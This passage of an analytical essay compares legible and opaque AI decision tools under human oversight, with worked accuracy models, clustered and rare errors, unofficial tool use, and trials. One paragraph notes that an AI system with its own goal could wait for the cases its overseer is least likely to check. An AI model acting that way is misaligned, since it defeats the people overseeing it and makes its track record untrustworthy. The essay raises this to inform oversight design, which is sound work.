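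If a tool is right with probability *a*, and its overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers, the final accuracy is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. The overseer improves on the tool only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), so a more accurate tool needs a more selective overseer. The legible tool's overseer has a ratio of 5, above the threshold of 4, but the opaque tool's overseer has a ratio of only 2, below the threshold of 11.5. Even the legible tool's overseer would lower the opaque tool's accuracy, to 86.8%.

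Some official guidance instead pushes overseers to disagree with their tools. Green describes documents that treat a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Suppose the opaque tool answers yes-or-no questions, and its overseer satisfies such a rule by reversing one answer in five at random. Only 75% of the final decisions would be right.

The opaque tool's advantage also depends on how much more accurate it is than the legible tool. With the same overseer, it has to be right about 85% of the time to match the 82% that the legible tool and its overseer achieve, so if its lead is less than about five points, the legible tool is the better choice. Rudin and London could therefore both be right about different tasks. Better oversight can make up for the accuracy gap on tables of well-prepared data, where it is often small, but probably not on scans, where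 it may be large.

These totals count every error equally. The ranking flips if the errors that remain with the opaque tool are, on average, more than about 1.5 times as harmful as those that remain with the legible one (18 ÷ 11.8). Some of the remaining errors are the overseer's own, so if only the opaque tool's uncaught errors are more harmful, they have to be about 1.9 times as harmful to flip the ranking. Real errors often differ by far more than that, as a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan do. An organisation that knows only the two accuracy figures therefore can't tell which arrangement is safer.

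### Errors that an average hides

Errors often occur in clusters. Grote describes deep-learning models that seemed to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A model that relied on shoulder position could fail on nearly every image from a hospital that positions its patients differently.

Suppose all eight of the opaque tool's errors occur among ten patients scanned on an older machine. The tool is wrong for 80% of these patients, although its overall accuracy is still 92%. A doctor who sees one of them a week would notice only an occasional odd result, but an auditor who sorted the results by machine would soon find the pattern. Legible tools also make clustered errors, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients, but an expert has a chance to find them by reading the model.

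An overseer can also make the same errors as the tool. If she learned her job from the same rules that the tool applies, she will tend to miss the same patients. The legible tool's overseer corrects 50% of its 20 errors but wrongly overrules eight right answers. If her correction rate falls below 40%, she corrects fewer than eight errors and does more harm than good.

Rare errors are hard to find by waiting for them to happen. Suppose the opaque tool makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 decisions and the legible tool never does. Over those 10,000 decisions, the opaque tool and its overseer make 620 fewer ordinary errors. The disaster has to be worse than all 620 together for the legible tool to be the better choice. One death might well be worse than 620 repeated blood tests, but not worse than 620 missed infections. An overseer who handles 2,000 cases a year would see such a mistake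 about once every five years, so she would have little chance to learn what it looks like. An expert who reads a legible model can find a flaw like this before anyone uses the model, if she thinks to question the right part.

The model fails when errors are deliberate, because its correction rates come from past cases. An attacker, or an AI system with its own goal, can wait for the cases that an overseer is least likely to check and would most regret getting wrong, so a long record of good answers is weak evidence that the next one will be good. A points score with seven inputs is too simple to contain a hidden goal, which may be the best reason to prefer legible tools when the stakes are very high.

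But people can exploit a rule they can read. If a bank reviews every transfer above $10,000, a fraudster who knows this will send $9,900. A points score also can't write software or run a research project. No legible agent is available for that kind of work, so overseers who insist on legibility must either do without an agent or use an illegible one outside the rules.

### Decisions that leave the review

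A hospital might officially allow only the legible tool from the worked model, while its doctors quietly consult the opaque tool on their own phones and follow its answer for 300 of every 1,000 decisions. With the same invented figures, the 700 official decisions would produce 126 errors and the 300 unofficial ones 24, so overall accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%.

The hospital has nevertheless lost control of nearly a third of its decisions. It can't count the 24 errors, notice if an update to the tool doubles them, or tell a patient how the doctor reached a decision. Its records would also show that everyone followed the policy.

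The evidence that legibility rules cause this is indirect. Many Claude Code users let the agent skip approval prompts, but they did so to avoid interruptions rather than a weaker tool. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a related problem in American government, the "capability-accountability trap". Agencies need experts to deal with complicated technology, but expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, Congress and the public to follow.

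Caputo reads recent Supreme Court decisions as moving power from expert agencies to institutions that are easier to understand, such as the courts and the presidency. The government is also cutting its expert staff while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo does not show that AI took over the decisions of the experts who left, but a push for simpler government can coincide with growing use of systems that few people understand.

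Demands for openness also give agencies a reason to avoid open decisions. Caputo describes a revision that took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. An agency that has to do this much work to decide openly may be tempted to make its next decision informally.

By the time a case reaches the overseer, someone else has made other important decisions, including which tool to use, what it predicts and the threshold for acting on it. Green therefore wants to move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

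Legible tools could be more useful in a review like this than in everyday decisions, because outsiders can read what they are asked to approve. Much of Rudin's argument therefore still holds despite Green's criticism. Green's evidence is mostly about people who judge one case at a time, often in a hurry, while Rudin's best examples concern appeals, audits and public debate, where people have time to study the tool.

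### A legible check on an opaque tool

An organisation can also run both tools and send a case to a person only when they disagree. Suppose the two tools in the worked model answer yes-or-no questions. The result depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| Per 100 decisions | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 73.6 | 78 |
| **Only the opaque tool right** | 18.4 | 14 |
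| **Only the legible tool right** | 6.4 | 2 |
| **Both wrong** | 1.6 | 6 |

If the tools' errors are unrelated, the reviewer gets about 25 disagreements in every 100 cases, including most of the opaque tool's errors. Those errors make up about a quarter of the cases she sees, far above the rate for most drug alerts. If she settles 85% of the disagreements correctly, the final accuracy is 94.7%, better than either tool alone.

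If both tools tend to fail on the same difficult patients, she sees 16 cases, and only two of them are errors by the opaque tool. The same 85% success rate then gives a final accuracy of 91.6%, slightly below the 92% that the opaque tool achieves alone. The arrangement also fails if she favours the tool she understands. If she always sides with it, the final accuracy is 80%, however accurate the opaque tool is. A hospital should therefore find out how often the tools fail on the same cases, and how well its reviewers settle disagreements, before it pays for both.

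Grote prefers to build something legible into the opaque model itself. He thinks people find simplicity attractive for reasons that may not help patients, but he concludes that models designed to be interpretable are the most promising option for medicine, if further studies confirm their benefits. He expects most of them to be hybrids, because simple models such as decision trees are unlikely to match the best opaque ones on difficult medical tasks.

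Grote's main example is a network that reads mammograms by comparing parts of the image with typical lesions that radiologists have marked. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network, so the accuracy lost to its restrictions is unknown. He also questions whether an explanation built into the last layers of a network is more faithful than one added on top.

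*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that ordinary added explanations, even when they are only rough approximations, can make a clinician and an AI system more accurate together and help the clinician justify the decision. The melanoma experiment fits the claim about accuracy, but it also suggests that such explanations are a poor check on the AI's errors.

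### Trials in place of explanations

London proposes testing whether a tool works and worrying less about why. Grote thinks this is right but incomplete, because he doubts that trial results will transfer to other settings. A drug that works in a well-designed trial will usually work in similar patients elsewhere, but an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff there use different cameras or label their data differently. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor.

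Each hospital would therefore have to test a model on its own patients and retest it after important updates. Caputo suggests similar rules for government. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a large enough change would require a new procedure. Courts would decide whether to defer to an agency based on whether it had audited its system properly, rather than on its expertise.

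A trial should include the overseer, since she may improve or worsen the tool's results. With the invented figures, a trial would need about 500 decisions per group, by a standard calculation, to detect the difference between 82% and 88.2%. Showing that the opaque tool does better alone than with its overseer would take nearly 1,000 per group. A busy hospital could collect that many within months, though both numbers would be larger if a few clinicians made most of the decisions.

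The same trial would reveal almost nothing about rare disasters. If they happen once in 10,000 decisions, a group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Researchers need about 30,000 decisions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Trials can replace explanations as evidence about common errors, but a hospital still needs another way to look for rare ones, such as expert inspection or planted test cases.

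### Legibility for decisions that people can contest

The citizens' juries wanted explanations more in criminal justice and recruitment than in medicine, and a policy could make a similar distinction. Blackman's review comes close to proposing such a policy. Blackman accepts that fairness rules out opaque tools that make clinical decisions alone, because patients must be able to understand and appeal against a decision, but allows opaque tools whose output a clinician reviews.

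This exemption looks too generous given Green's evidence. Suppose an opaque tool ranks patients for a scarce treatment and a doctor approves the ranking. A patient near the bottom can complain to the doctor, but the doctor can't tell her why the tool put her there. If the doctor usually approves whatever the tool recommends, her complaint achieves very little.

A more useful test is whether the person affected could use the reasons to change the result. Someone who is refused a benefit and told why can show that the agency counted the same income twice. A patient with a suspected brain bleed can't use an explanation to dispute the scan, so a second scan would help her more. Legible rules are also valuable when no later event can show who was right. For example, a trial can measure how many patients survive under a ranking, but not whether the ranking was fair. In an emergency, nobody has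 time to discuss the reasons beforehand, but a legible rule lets the family challenge the decision afterwards.

Reserving legible tools for these decisions still leads to more errors before appeals when the tools are less accurate. In the worked model, the legible tool and its overseer leave 18 wrong decisions in 100, compared with 11.8 for the opaque tool. If nobody can successfully appeal against the opaque tool's decisions, appeals must correct 6.2 of the 18, or about a third, to bring the legible tool's errors down to the same number. That may be hard to achieve, since many people, Green expects, will have neither the means nor the knowledge to request a review.
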